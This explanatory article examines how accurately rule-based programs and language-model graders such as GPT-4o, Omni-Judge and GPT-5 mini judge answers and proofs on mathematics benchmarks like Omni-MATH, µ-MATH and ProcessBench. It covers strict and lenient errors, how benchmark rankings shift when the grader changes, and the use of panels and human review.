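Some graders are given the answers to compare but not the problem. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of graders for mathematical reasoning, includes two versions of a grading prompt, one with the question and one with only the two answers. The shorter version is adequate for comparing fractions, but it omits details stated in the question, such as that m is a positive integer or that the task was to factor.

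### What a program misses

The largest catalogue of false negatives covers errors made by Prime Verifier, a rule-based program that can recognise some equivalent expressions. Xu and colleagues used it to grade answers from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which attempted over 250,000 problems four times each. The program rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models regraded these, and Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both models accepted it.

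By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this as a share of all the solver's responses. In a manual check of 200 of the 87,000, 199 were correct and the other lacked a component, so the 38.5% is unlikely to be much too high. It could be too low, because it omits any correct answer that either model failed to recognise.

Xu and colleagues sorted the causes into seven classes with 31 subcategories, using one of the two models to label them. The three most common were:

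- language, where one of the answers contains ordinary words;
- formatting, such as a missing space or a different delimiter;
- notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

All three are mostly problems of reading, which language models are good at, so a model can recognize many correct answers that a rule-based program rejects, without doing much mathematics. On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o accepted 545 of the 2,309 o1-mini answers that the program had rejected, or 24%. If the causes were similar there, most of the 545 were easy for it, and we can infer little from that figure about how well it handles closed forms and families of solutions. The taxonomy may also undercount these harder cases, because the two labelling models were most likely to fail on them.

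Programs like these are the strictest graders in common use. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, three of them accepted only 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct answers to one set of questions, though at least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct. The questions were more varied than ordinary mathematics problems, on which the program that accepted 47% did considerably better.

### Strict and lenient graders

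Model graders can also be strict, making mostly false negatives, or lenient, making mostly false positives. In *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) checked 100 verdicts from each of three models by hand to choose a grader for GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and found both kinds.

| Grader | False positives | False negatives |
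|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-27b | 15% | 0% |

Every error involved units. Goldie and colleagues don't print the answers, but units can lead a grader to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. If the problem asks for a time in hours and the reference answer is 3, a strict grader may reject "180 minutes" because it doesn't contain a 3, and a lenient grader may accept "3 minutes" because it does.

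GPT-4o was strict even though the grading prompt included a note that the same answer can be written in several ways, with "10", "10.00", "$10" and "$10.00" as equivalent examples. The prompt also instructed the model to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict.

The percentages are whole numbers from 100 verdicts, so they probably count errors among all the verdicts. In that case, GPT-4o rejected more than 10% of the *correct* answers. The sample is small, so the Wilson interval for 10 errors in 100 is wide, from 5.5% to 17.4%. But if the three models graded similar answers, the same solver would score about 25 points more under Gemma than under GPT-4o. Goldie and colleagues, who chose Gemini 1.5 Pro as their grader, found that the graders still agreed on which models were better.

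GPT-4o made more grading errors on GSM8K problems than in the Omni-MATH test, even though GSM8K problems are far easier than olympiad problems. How hard a problem is to solve is a poor predictor of how hard its answer is to compare with the reference answer. Unit errors are probably rarer on Omni-MATH, where most answers are pure numbers or expressions.

GPT-4, the older model, has failed on an even simpler comparison, sometimes rejecting an expression like √4 because the expected answer was 2. Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Final Answers*, used it to grade five OpenAI models on 110 college-algebra problems. Human reviewers checked its verdicts and overruled these rejections when the answer was mathematically accurate. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

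Their prompt explains some of the trouble. GPT-4 had to answer only "True" or "False" on whether one answer equals the other, so it could not write out any algebra first. The prompt as printed also leaves out the original problem. The problems came from tutoring software whose topics include radicals and factoring. If the task was to simplify √4, then rejecting √4 as an answer was reasonable.

A prompt can make a grader too strict or too lenient. For questions that need a web search, Goldie and colleagues told the grader to rely on the answer key rather than its own knowledge, which favours strictness, whereas their mathematics prompt favours leniency.

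It is hard to write one prompt that keeps a grader from being either too strict about form or too lenient about mistakes. When Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, grade disputed answers under several prompts, many of its verdicts still conflicted. They found no prompt that worked on every dataset and wrote separate ones for some, including a Chinese prompt for a set of Chinese questions. In the errors they analyzed, some graders rejected answers over format, and some were too forgiving of conceptual mistakes in fluent responses. Telling a grader to overlook differences in form helps with the first problem but may make the second worse.

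### One hundred disagreements

The most detailed study of equivalence errors on Omni-MATH is an audit by Ballon and colleagues. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed 338 times over GPT-5's answers to the 4,181 cleaned problems. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and recorded the cause of each wrong verdict.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged equivalence | 75 | 1 |
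| Followed its instructions too literally, or ignored them | 10 | 1 |
| Error in the dataset | 5 | 9 |
| Extracted the wrong final answer | 2 | 0 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 |
| All wrong verdicts | 86 | 12 |

The causes listed for Omni-Judge's wrong verdicts add up to 92, although it gave only 86 wrong verdicts. Ballon and colleagues don't explain the difference, but some verdicts may have had two causes. They also give each total a margin of one.

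Excluding dataset errors, such as wrong reference answers, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of the 84 cases where the two judges disagreed, and GPT-5 mini was wrong in the other 3. This gives the 96.4% that Ballon and colleagues report for Omni-Judge. The Wilson interval is 90% to 99%, so the sample is large enough to show that GPT-5 mini was nearly always right in these disagreements.

The 96.4% applies only to answers on which the graders disagreed, and they agreed on 92% of all answers, so it is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. If 86% of all 338 disagreements were Omni-Judge's mistakes, it misgraded about 290 answers, or 7% of the total. Any answers that both graders got wrong would add to that number.

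Omni-Judge often made errors in both directions, and the category of misjudged equivalence includes answers it wrongly accepted as well as those it wrongly rejected. GPT-5 scored 84.5% under GPT-5 mini and 83.5% under Omni-Judge, a difference of about 44 answers. Since the two judges disagreed on 338 answers, GPT-5 mini must have accepted about 191 that Omni-Judge rejected, and Omni-Judge about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Omni-Judge's score for GPT-5 looks accurate mainly because its errors nearly cancelled out.

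One of the disagreements needed only school arithmetic. A conical flask contains water 1 inch deep when it stands on its base and 2 inches deep when it is upside down, and the problem asks for the height h of the cone. In the upright flask, the water fills everything except a small cone of height h − 1 at the top. Upside down, it fills a cone of height 2. The volumes of similar cones are proportional to the cubes of their heights, so

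h³ − (h − 1)³ = 2³

This simplifies to 3h² − 3h − 7 = 0, and the positive root is (3 + √93)/6, or about 2.11 inches. GPT-5 gave this answer. The reference answer is 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number, since 1/2 = 3/6. GPT-5 mini wrote out that step and accepted the answer. Omni-Judge rejected it, citing a mistake in GPT-5's handling of the water depths that GPT-5 had not made. A computer algebra program would easily have confirmed that the two forms are equal.

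The other example is much harder. A problem from a Chinese team selection test takes the numbers a₁, …, aₙ, which are 1 to n in some order, and asks for the smallest possible value of the sum of min(aᵢ, 2i − 1). The reference answer is the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5's answer was ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 4, the reference answer is

min(4, 1) + min(3, 3) + min(2, 5) + min(1, 7) = 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7

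GPT-5's formula gives 20/3, which rounds up to 7.

However, checking a few values is not enough. If GPT-5 had rounded down instead, its formula would have been right for n = 2, 3, 5 and 6, but wrong for n = 1, 4 and 7. A grader that tried only n = 2 and n = 3 would have accepted a wrong answer.

A proof has to cover every n. The terms of the sum start as the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, until these reach the falling sequence n + 1 − i. From there the terms count down to 1. The first k odd numbers add up to k², which gives three cases:

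- If n = 3q, the sum is q² + q(2q + 1) = 3q² + q, which is exactly n(n + 1)/3.
- If n = 3q + 1, the sum is q² + (q + 1)(2q + 1) = 3q² + 3q + 1. Here n(n + 1)/3 is 3q² + 3q + 2/3, which rounds up to the same number.
- If n = 3q + 2, the sum is (q + 1)² + (q + 1)(2q + 1) = (q + 1)(3q + 2), which is again exactly n(n + 1)/3.

GPT-5 mini divided the sum in the same way and accepted the answer. Omni-Judge rejected it because only one of the two expressions contained a rounding function. It compared how the formulas looked and had little room for further analysis, because Ballon and colleagues limited its reply to 300 tokens. GPT-5 mini can reason before it replies, and its reply format also put the reasoning before the verdict.

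Five models also helped the mathematicians check this example, including GPT-5, whose answer was under review. A model may repeat its own mistake when it checks its work, but this risk makes no difference here because the proof is short enough to check by hand.

Omni-Judge also did worse on the tagged problems, such as those with a missing figure. In the 176 disagreements over answers to these problems, Omni-Judge was wrong 65% of the time and GPT-5 mini was wrong 7% of the time.

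Omni-Judge made all of these errors. It is a much smaller model than GPT-4o and weaker at mathematics, and GPT-4o avoided nearly all of its errors in the 2024 test. Ballon and colleagues didn't run GPT-4o on the disputed answers, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised the two forms of √93 or the closed form of the sum.

### GPT-4o on formulas and equations

Two studies compare GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels on far more answers than the Omni-MATH test did. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 19 models on 24 benchmarks, including the AIME and MATH. They added rewritten versions of many answers, with three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical reference answer. GPT-4o graded 95.8% of the mathematical answers correctly in the main test set and 94.8% on benchmarks they had held back.

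GPT-4o's F1 fell much further, from 95.3% to 87.9%, mostly because a smaller share of the answers in the held-back set were correct. The accuracy and F1 together imply that only 19% to 24% of those answers were correct. GPT-4o rejected about 22% of the correct answers if all its errors there were false negatives, or accepted about 6% of the wrong ones if all were false positives. Without a split between the two kinds of error, its false negative rate could be anywhere from zero to about 22%.

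The labels may make GPT-4o look like a slightly better grader than it is. It had labelled every answer twice before people did, and it produced most of the rewritten mathematical forms. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the human annotators saw GPT-4o's labels.

They also tested whether GPT-4o grades better when it reasons step by step first. On mathematics, its accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points in the main set and fell by about as much in the held-back set, while the cost of grading the whole main set rose by half. The Omni-MATH prompt, which asks for the verdict before the justification, therefore probably did little harm to GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary answers. Reasoning first could still help with the few answers that take real algebra to check.

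*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of equivalence because it reports results by answer type. It contains 1,000 questions from 41 sources, each with one correct and one wrong answer. At least two people labelled every answer. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o correctly judged 93.2% of the 2,000 answers. The table shows results for some of the mathematical answer types, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

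| Type of answer | Right verdicts by GPT-4o | Accuracy | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 49 of 50 | 98.0% | 89.5–99.6% |
| Integer | 62 of 64 | 96.9% | 89.3–99.1% |
| Interval | 121 of 128 | 94.5% | 89.1–97.3% |
| Several values | 54 of 62 | 87.1% | 76.6–93.3% |
| Formula | 110 of 130 | 84.6% | 77.4–89.8% |
| Equation | 50 of 64 | 78.1% | 66.6–86.5% |

GPT-4o is good at reading sets and intervals but much worse at comparing formulas and equations. Because half the answers of each type are correct, Youden's J, which is 0 for random guessing, equals twice the accuracy minus 1. GPT-4o's J is 0.86 overall, 0.69 for formulas and 0.56 for equations. In the Omni-MATH test, it was probably between 0.93 and 0.97.

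Yan and colleagues looked at the answers that model graders most often misjudged. An unsimplified expression can look very different from the reference answer, and graders tend to reject it without working out whether the two are equal. They also often reject a correct list of values because its order differs. Both errors are false negatives, and GPT-4o's success with the four reordered quadruples evidently doesn't guarantee that it always ignores order. However, these findings cover model graders in general, and Yan and colleagues don't divide GPT-4o's own errors into false negatives and false positives.

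These results are compatible with the 98% on Omni-MATH, because a typical sample of 100 answers would contain only about 8 correct formulas. If GPT-4o rejected 15% of those, it would make about one error.

VerifyBench also has a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five other models split three to two. GPT-4o graded 72.6% of them correctly. Human annotators had judged 709 of the answers incorrect, so a grader that rejected every answer would have scored 70.9%. Math-Verify, a rule-based program, scored 76.0%. Of the 88 answers that were mathematical expressions, Math-Verify graded 73 correctly and GPT-4o graded 58 correctly.

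The program's strictness helps here because most disputed answers were wrong. Yan and colleagues attribute this imbalance to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. Leniency may therefore be as serious a risk as strictness on disputed answers. The hard set is a poor guide to GPT-4o's average accuracy because it excludes every answer on which the five models agreed and is 43% multiple choice.

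Small models can do better than Omni-Judge if their training includes equivalent forms. Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter grader, about the size of Omni-Judge, partly on rewritten answers. It matched GPT-4o's accuracy of 94.8% on the mathematics in their held-out benchmarks. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write up to three alternative forms of each reference answer, checked them with computer algebra, and trained their CompassVerifier models on the results. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter version was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o on ordinary expressions (88.6% against 90.2%) and far more accurate on disputed ones (85.2% against 65.9%). Omni-Judge's difficulty with equivalent answers is therefore probably due as much to its training data as to its size.

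## Harder problems, stronger solvers and newer graders

The case for GPT-4o depends on it grading other solvers' answers as accurately as it graded those in the 2024 test. The three solvers in that test got 26% to 36% of Omni-MATH right, while the five leading models of 2025 that Ballon and colleagues tested got roughly 80% to 90% of the cleaned problems right.

### What changes when solvers improve

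GPT-4o's agreement with people can change with the solver's accuracy, even if GPT-4o's error rates stay the same. If both of its errors in 2024 were false negatives, it rejected about 6.5% of correct answers. With a solver that is right 90% of the time, it would grade about three times as many correct answers, and agreement would fall from 98% to 94%. If both errors were false positives, agreement would rise to 99.7% with the same solver.

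Stronger solvers also answer harder problems correctly. Gao and colleagues divide Omni-MATH into four difficulty tiers, and the three solvers in the 2024 sample averaged 68% on the easiest and 18% on the hardest. Even if the sample had included 25 answers from the hardest tier, only four or five would have been correct. The test therefore provides very little evidence on whether GPT-4o recognises a correct answer to a very hard problem.

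Newer solvers are also allowed to write much more. Gao and colleagues limited most solvers to 2,048 tokens, but Ballon and colleagues allowed Gemini 3 Pro 64,000 and set no limit for GPT-5. Most of GPT-5's output is reasoning that is not shown to the grader. On the problem about mn − 1 dividing m² + n², it used 21,504 tokens for reasoning and 796 for its reply. On the problem about the conical flask, its reply was 24 tokens long.

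A short reply can be harder to check, even though it is easier to read. For the Chinese team selection problem, GPT-5's reply derived its closed form from a sum, and GPT-5 mini's verdict noted that this sum matched the reference answer. If GPT-5 had printed only ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, GPT-5 mini would have had to work out how the formula related to the reference answer. A grader may therefore do better with a solver that shows its derivation than with an equally good one that prints only the result.

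### Five solvers under two graders

Ballon and colleagues graded every solver's answers to the 4,181 cleaned problems twice, once with Omni-Judge and once with GPT-5 mini.

| Solver | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 86.87% | −0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 84.53% | +1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 89.93% | +6.50 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.45% | 82.95% | +5.50 |
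| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 79.29% | +4.36 |

Gemini 3 Pro moves from third place to first. The other four stay in the same order, though GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek shrinks from 6.0 points to 1.6.

The usual confidence intervals account for chance in which problems are in the benchmark, but not for grading errors. Two graders can therefore produce opposite rankings that each look statistically clear. Kimi's interval lies entirely above Gemini's under Omni-Judge and entirely below it under GPT-5 mini.

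GPT-5 mini's grades put Gemini 5.4 points ahead of GPT-5, but Omni-Judge's put them level and rank Kimi above both. Unless GPT-5 mini is badly wrong about Gemini, Omni-Judge's error rates must differ between solvers, because if they were the same, a better solver would always get a higher score, apart from chance. An agreement figure measured on one solver's answers would therefore have been a poor guide to how accurately Omni-Judge grades another's.

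The differences are largest on hard problems. The next table shows how many points each solver gained when GPT-5 mini replaced Omni-Judge, with the problems split into four tiers by difficulty quartile.

| Solver | Tier 1 (easiest) | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +3.3 | +4.7 | +8.7 | +12.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | +3.1 | +4.7 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.5 | +3.9 | +5.7 | +6.7 |
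| GPT-5 | +2.3 | +2.0 | +1.6 | −2.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | +1.5 | +1.4 | −1.1 | −3.9 |

On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge gave lower scores than GPT-5 mini to three solvers and higher scores to the other two. Changing the grader shifts Gemini's score on these problems by almost 16 points relative to Kimi's. Kimi's total barely changes, partly because gains on easy problems cancel losses on hard ones.

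Calculus scores changed most, with gains from 3.0 points for Kimi to 11.7 for DeepSeek. But only 203 of the problems are in calculus, compared with 1,876 in algebra. Gemini's gain of 8.2 points in algebra amounts to about 154 problems, more than half of its total gain of about 272. In discrete mathematics, GPT-5 and Kimi lost points under GPT-5 mini. Algebra and calculus may have gained more because their answers are more often formulas with many equivalent forms, which Omni-Judge is known to handle poorly, but Ballon and colleagues did not test this.

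Some of the change may be unrelated to mathematical skill. Ballon and colleagues ran Omni-Judge with a context of 4,096 tokens, which had to hold the instructions, the worked example, the problem, the reference answer, the solver's reply and Omni-Judge's own report. A long reply might not have fitted, and the software might have cut off its final answer. If solvers write more on harder problems, this could explain why three of them lost more points on those problems.

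Nobody has tested this possibility. The human audit can't settle it, because on the cleaned problems it covered only GPT-5's answers, and the GPT-5 replies printed in the paper are all under 800 tokens. For the three solvers whose scores changed most, Ballon and colleagues checked only disagreements on the tagged problems, which don't count towards these scores. Rerunning Omni-Judge with a longer context would show whether Gemini's jump comes from a weak grader or a badly configured one.

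### Does a benchmark saturate when the solver outgrows the grader?

A benchmark is *saturated* when better solvers no longer get noticeably better scores. This normally happens when scores are close to 100%. Ballon and colleagues argue that it can happen earlier, because a solver more capable than its grader gives correct answers that the grader can't recognise as correct. They describe saturation as a property of the dataset, the solver and the grader together.

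If a grader rejects 6.5% of correct answers, even a perfect solver will score only 93.5%. A solver that is right 95% of the time would score about 89% if the grader accepted no wrong answers. More than half of the rejected answers would be correct, so anyone studying the solver's apparent failures would mostly be looking at grading errors.

However, a constant false negative rate lowers scores without stopping them from rising. Under the same grader, a solver that improves by 10 points still gains 9.35. Scores level off below the ceiling only if the grader rejects a growing share of correct answers as solvers improve.

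The results for Gemini fit that description, since Omni-Judge's scores didn't show its lead over GPT-5 at all. But Omni-Judge gave Kimi 87%, so it had not reached a general limit at 83%. Ballon and colleagues conclude that Omni-Judge can't differentiate between models' abilities, but it does separate the solvers, though apparently in the wrong order. Its scores span 12.1 points, compared with 10.6 for GPT-5 mini.

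A grader also doesn't have to be better at mathematics than the solver. GPT-5 mini is a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5, yet it was wrong in only 3 of the 84 audited disagreements that did not involve dataset errors. Except in cases such as the infinite family of pairs, comparing an answer with a reference usually takes less skill than finding the answer. GPT-4o, for example, accepted twice as many answers from o1-mini as from itself.

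The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the grader's ability. GPT-5 mini is a stronger model than Omni-Judge, but it also used a different prompt, adapted from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, and could reason before giving a verdict. Any of these differences could account for some of the change.

The largest gap in the evidence is the answers that both graders rejected. The published totals imply that there are about 500 of these for GPT-5, and no one checked them by hand. If 50 were correct, GPT-5's true score would be 1.2 points higher, and neither grader's results would show it. Researchers would have to check these answers before they could tell whether GPT-5's remaining failures are real or grading errors.

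Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini make some of the same errors on the problems that Ballon and colleagues removed from the cleaned set. On the estimation problems among them, the two graders gave the same verdict on 88% of GPT-5's answers, but both often marked strong estimates wrong. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right when both have been told to follow the same reference answer.

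### Strong and weak graders on university mathematics

A larger labelled test of GPT-4o comes from outside olympiad mathematics. Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024) built U-MATH, a benchmark of 1,100 university-level problems, and µ-MATH, a companion test for graders with 1,084 labelled solutions, four to each of 271 problems. Toloka's *U-MATH / μ-MATH leaderboard* lists an F1 of 77.4% for GPT-4o. This is the average of two F1 scores, one with "correct" as the positive verdict and one with "wrong".

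The published rates are detailed enough to reconstruct the table of verdicts.

| | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label: correct | 407 | 174 |
| Label: wrong | 71 | 432 |

GPT-4o rejected 29.9% of the correct solutions and accepted 14.1% of the wrong ones, agreeing with the labels only 77% of the time. Its J is 0.56, the same as on equations in VerifyBench. It was strict here, as it was with units on GSM8K.

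The µ-MATH solutions must be unusually hard to mark. Toloka also uses GPT-4o to grade the whole of U-MATH, where o1 scores 86.8%. If GPT-4o rejected 30% of all correct answers, even a perfect solver could score no more than 70%, so it can't be rejecting much more than 13% of o1's correct answers to U-MATH. µ-MATH is a good test of how graders handle awkward answers, but it greatly overstates how often GPT-4o fails on ordinary ones.

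Later reasoning models do better, though they don't all err in the same direction. The table also shows how many U-MATH problems each model solved, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Grader | Solved on U-MATH | F1 as grader | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.8% | 89.5% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| o1-mini | 76.3% | 84.8% | 16.7% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.7% | 82.2% | 23.2% | 12.3% |
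| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 83.6% | 81.0% | 10.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.1% | 80.7% | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50.2% | 77.4% | 29.9% | 14.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.7% | 74.8% | 37.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 59.5% | 74.0% | 19.1% | 33.2% |

The percentages in the first four rows imply that Toloka tested these models on only 276 of the solutions, so small differences between them mean little. But o1's false negative rate has a Wilson interval of about 6% to 16%, far below GPT-4o's 26% to 34%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

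Solving ability helps a model grade but does not determine how well it grades. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 9 points higher than GPT-4o on U-MATH, but as a grader it accepted a third of the wrong solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved far fewer problems than Qwen but had a slightly higher F1 as a grader.

µ-MATH also shows what happens to GPT-4o's reliability as solvers improve, because the leaderboard gives separate results for each of the four solvers. The rows below run from the weakest solver to the strongest, with figures calculated from the published rates.

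| Solutions that were correct | GPT-4o's false negative rate | GPT-4o's false positive rate | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 28.9% | 9.2% | 83.8% |
| 52% | 27.9% | 16.8% | 77.5% |
| 57% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 74.2% |
| 70% | 29.6% | 17.1% | 74.2% |

GPT-4o rejected about the same share of correct solutions from every solver, and the small differences could be chance. This is encouraging for anyone correcting GPT-4o's scores, because the correction needs error rates that stay the same across solvers. Agreement still falls by almost ten points. A little over half of the fall occurs because there are more correct solutions that GPT-4o could wrongly reject, and most of the rest occurs because its false positive rate is lower on the weakest solver.

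All four solvers are far weaker than the best current ones, at least on these problems, so the table doesn't rule out that GPT-4o would reject more correct answers from a model like Gemini 3 Pro.

### GPT-5 as a grader of exam answers

Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, tested a newer grader on a much larger set of answers. Their benchmark consists of mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, and GPT-5 decides whether each solver's answer matches the reference. They checked GPT-5's grading against that of a program, which found a final answer in 70,431 of 95,072 replies to questions with integer answers. GPT-5 agreed with the program on 99.31% of the replies where it found one.

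The two graders disagreed on 483 replies. GPT-5 accepted 351 that the program rejected and rejected 132 that the program accepted. The program probably made most of the mistakes, even though these numbers make GPT-5 look lenient. When the solver had put its answer in a box or written only the answer, the two disagreed on just 20 of 44,982 replies. The other 463 disagreements were on replies where the program had to guess which number was the final answer. Park and colleagues found that the program typically picked up an intermediate result, which would make it reject a correct reply.

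Whether or not the solver had reasoned at length, GPT-5 agreed with the program on almost all replies with a clearly marked answer (99.958% in one condition and 99.953% in the other). Overall agreement was half a point lower for the long replies because the program had to guess more often. These results are good evidence that GPT-5's reliability carries over between styles of answer, at least for integers.

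The test leaves out the cases where a model grader would be most useful. Park and colleagues excluded the 112 questions whose answers were fractions, expressions or other forms, so the grader only had to compare integers, which takes no algebra. They also excluded the quarter of replies in which the program found no answer. The 70,431 replies answer only 227 questions, about 310 each, so they carry less information than the same number of replies to different questions would. No people labelled the answers, so the 99.31% isn't comparable to GPT-4o's 98%, which measures agreement with human annotators.

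### Second graders, panels and human review

When one grader is not reliable enough, researchers can add a second and send the disagreements to people. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses this method to build a test for graders. The reasoning model o3 and the program Math-Verify graded answers from two open models, and eight annotators settled 200 cases where the two graders disagreed. Only Math-Verify had accepted the answer in 100 of these cases, and only o3 had in the rest. The annotators could reply "I don't know", which kept forced guesses out of the labels.

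The even split provides enough cases to study both kinds of disagreement, but it does not reflect how often each kind occurs. Estimating a grader's overall error rate therefore requires weighting the two halves by their real frequencies. Even weighted, the sample leaves out answers that both graders misjudged.

Ballon and colleagues recommend using several graders for contested answers but did not test this. Their audit suggests that, for GPT-5, people would have to review 338 answers instead of 4,181 and would find about 40 grading errors by GPT-5 mini, mostly caused by faulty problems or reference answers. Correcting these errors would change the score GPT-5 mini gives GPT-5 by at most one point. Repairing the reference answers would help more, because it would improve the grading of every later solver.

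How well a pair of graders works depends on whether they misgrade the same solutions. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Math-72B are a promising pair on µ-MATH because one is strict and the other lenient. Suppose people review every solution on which the two disagree. If the graders' errors were independent, people would review about 409 of the 1,084 solutions, and about 57 errors would remain among the rest, compared with 245 for GPT-4o alone. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, people would review only 159 solutions, but 182 errors would remain. A low rate of disagreement can therefore mean either that both graders are good or that they share the same weaknesses.

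A panel replaces the human reviewer with a majority vote. If three graders each make errors at rate e, independently of one another, the majority is wrong at a rate of

3e² − 2e³

If three graders each had a 5% error rate and made errors independently, their majority vote would be wrong about 0.7% of the time. Real graders come closer to this rate if their training data and methods differ. If all three fail on the same unsimplified formulas, voting doesn't correct those errors.

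Voting also does little to correct a bias that the graders share. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were all strict on µ-MATH, with false negative rates of 30%, 41% and 38%. Even if their errors were independent, a majority vote of the three would reject about 30% of correct solutions, no better than GPT-4o alone, though the false positive rate would fall from GPT-4o's 14% to about 4%. When grading a strong solver, whose answers are mostly correct, replacing the panel with o1 would help far more.

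Comparing graders cannot reveal the errors that all of them make, so people also need to check a random sample of the answers on which the graders agree. For GPT-5 on Omni-MATH, the 500 or so answers that both graders rejected would be the most useful place to start. If annotators checked 100 of them and found none correct, the upper Wilson limit would be about 18 correct answers among the 500, or less than half a point of GPT-5's score.

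## Grading full solutions and proofs

The graders described so far compare a final answer with a stored one, which doesn't work for proofs. If a problem says "prove that C is the midpoint of XY", every solver ends with that statement, so the marks depend on the steps that lead to it. A program can check those steps if the solver writes them in a formal language such as Lean, but olympiad solutions are normally in ordinary prose. A person or a model then has to decide whether each step follows, whether a gap matters, and how many of the seven points an incomplete attempt deserves. GPT-4o did not have to make these decisions when it reached 98% agreement with the students on Omni-MATH.

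### Right answers from flawed arguments

Luong and colleagues reproduce a solution by OpenAI's o3 that reaches the right answer by an almost worthless argument. The problem asks for all strictly increasing functions g that take every real value and satisfy g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. o3 guessed that g is a straight line, g(x) = ax + b, and substituted this into the equation. The coefficients of x give a² = a + 20, so a is 5 or −4, and the constant terms give b = 0. Since g is increasing, a must be 5.

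o3 concluded that g(x) = 5x is the only solution, which is true. But it had ruled out only the other straight lines, and the hard part is to rule out everything else. A final-answer grader would give this full marks, and an IMO marker would give it few points or none.

Solutions to hard problems often reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected step-by-step solutions from open Qwen and Llama models and had people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics look for the first wrong step in each. Among solutions with a correct final answer, errors appeared in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. At the Omni-MATH rate, a model that gets 36% of the final answers right would have given sound solutions to only about 17% of the problems.

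The 51.8% figure (259 of 500 solutions) may be somewhat high. A language model decided which final answers were correct, so a few of the 259 may have had wrong answers. The experts also counted a missing justification as an error, which is normal for a proof but strict for a problem that asks only for a number. The solvers date from 2024, and stronger ones probably make fewer such errors.

### GPT-4o as a checker of steps

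Zheng and colleagues also provide the most direct test of a GPT-4-class model on this task, published in December 2024. They measured how well GPT-4o and other models could find the errors that the experts had identified. Each model received a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps, without a reference solution, and had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none.

| Source of the problems | GPT-4o: found the first error | GPT-4o: passed a sound solution | o1-mini: found the first error | o1-mini: passed a sound solution |
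|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.0% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 97.9% |
| MATH | 54.4% | 76.6% | 83.5% | 95.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 45.8% | 58.4% | 80.2% | 95.6% |
| Omni-MATH | 45.2% | 65.6% | 74.8% | 91.7% |

The Omni-MATH part of the test has 759 flawed solutions and 241 sound ones, so GPT-4o gave exactly the right verdict on about half of the 1,000.

The 45.2% may understate how well GPT-4o notices flaws. If the first error is in step 4 and GPT-4o points to step 5, the test counts a failure, although the verdict would be correct on a benchmark that needs only "sound" or "flawed". This location requirement does not affect the results on sound solutions, where GPT-4o reported an error in about 83 of the 241 (34%, with a Wilson interval of 29% to 41%). Even if it never passed a flawed solution, its Youden's J could be no higher than 0.66, compared with an estimated 0.93 to 0.97 for final answers.

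Other models of the time had the opposite weakness. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 91% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 37% of the flawed ones. o1-mini, which reasons at length before it replies, was far better than GPT-4o at both tasks. Reasoning first made little difference when GPT-4o graded ordinary final answers, but it apparently helps much more with checking a long argument.

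These results cast doubt on the error analysis in the Omni-MATH paper. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyze solutions step by step, and concluded from its output that the best models' most common error was faulty logic. If GPT-4o was as unreliable there as in ProcessBench, many of the errors it classified were actually in a different step or did not exist.

The conclusion may still be right, because human experts later reached a similar one. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025), experts classified the first serious error in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and flawed logic was again the most common kind. But the solutions came from newer reasoning models, so this doesn't confirm GPT-4o's counts for any particular solver in 2024.

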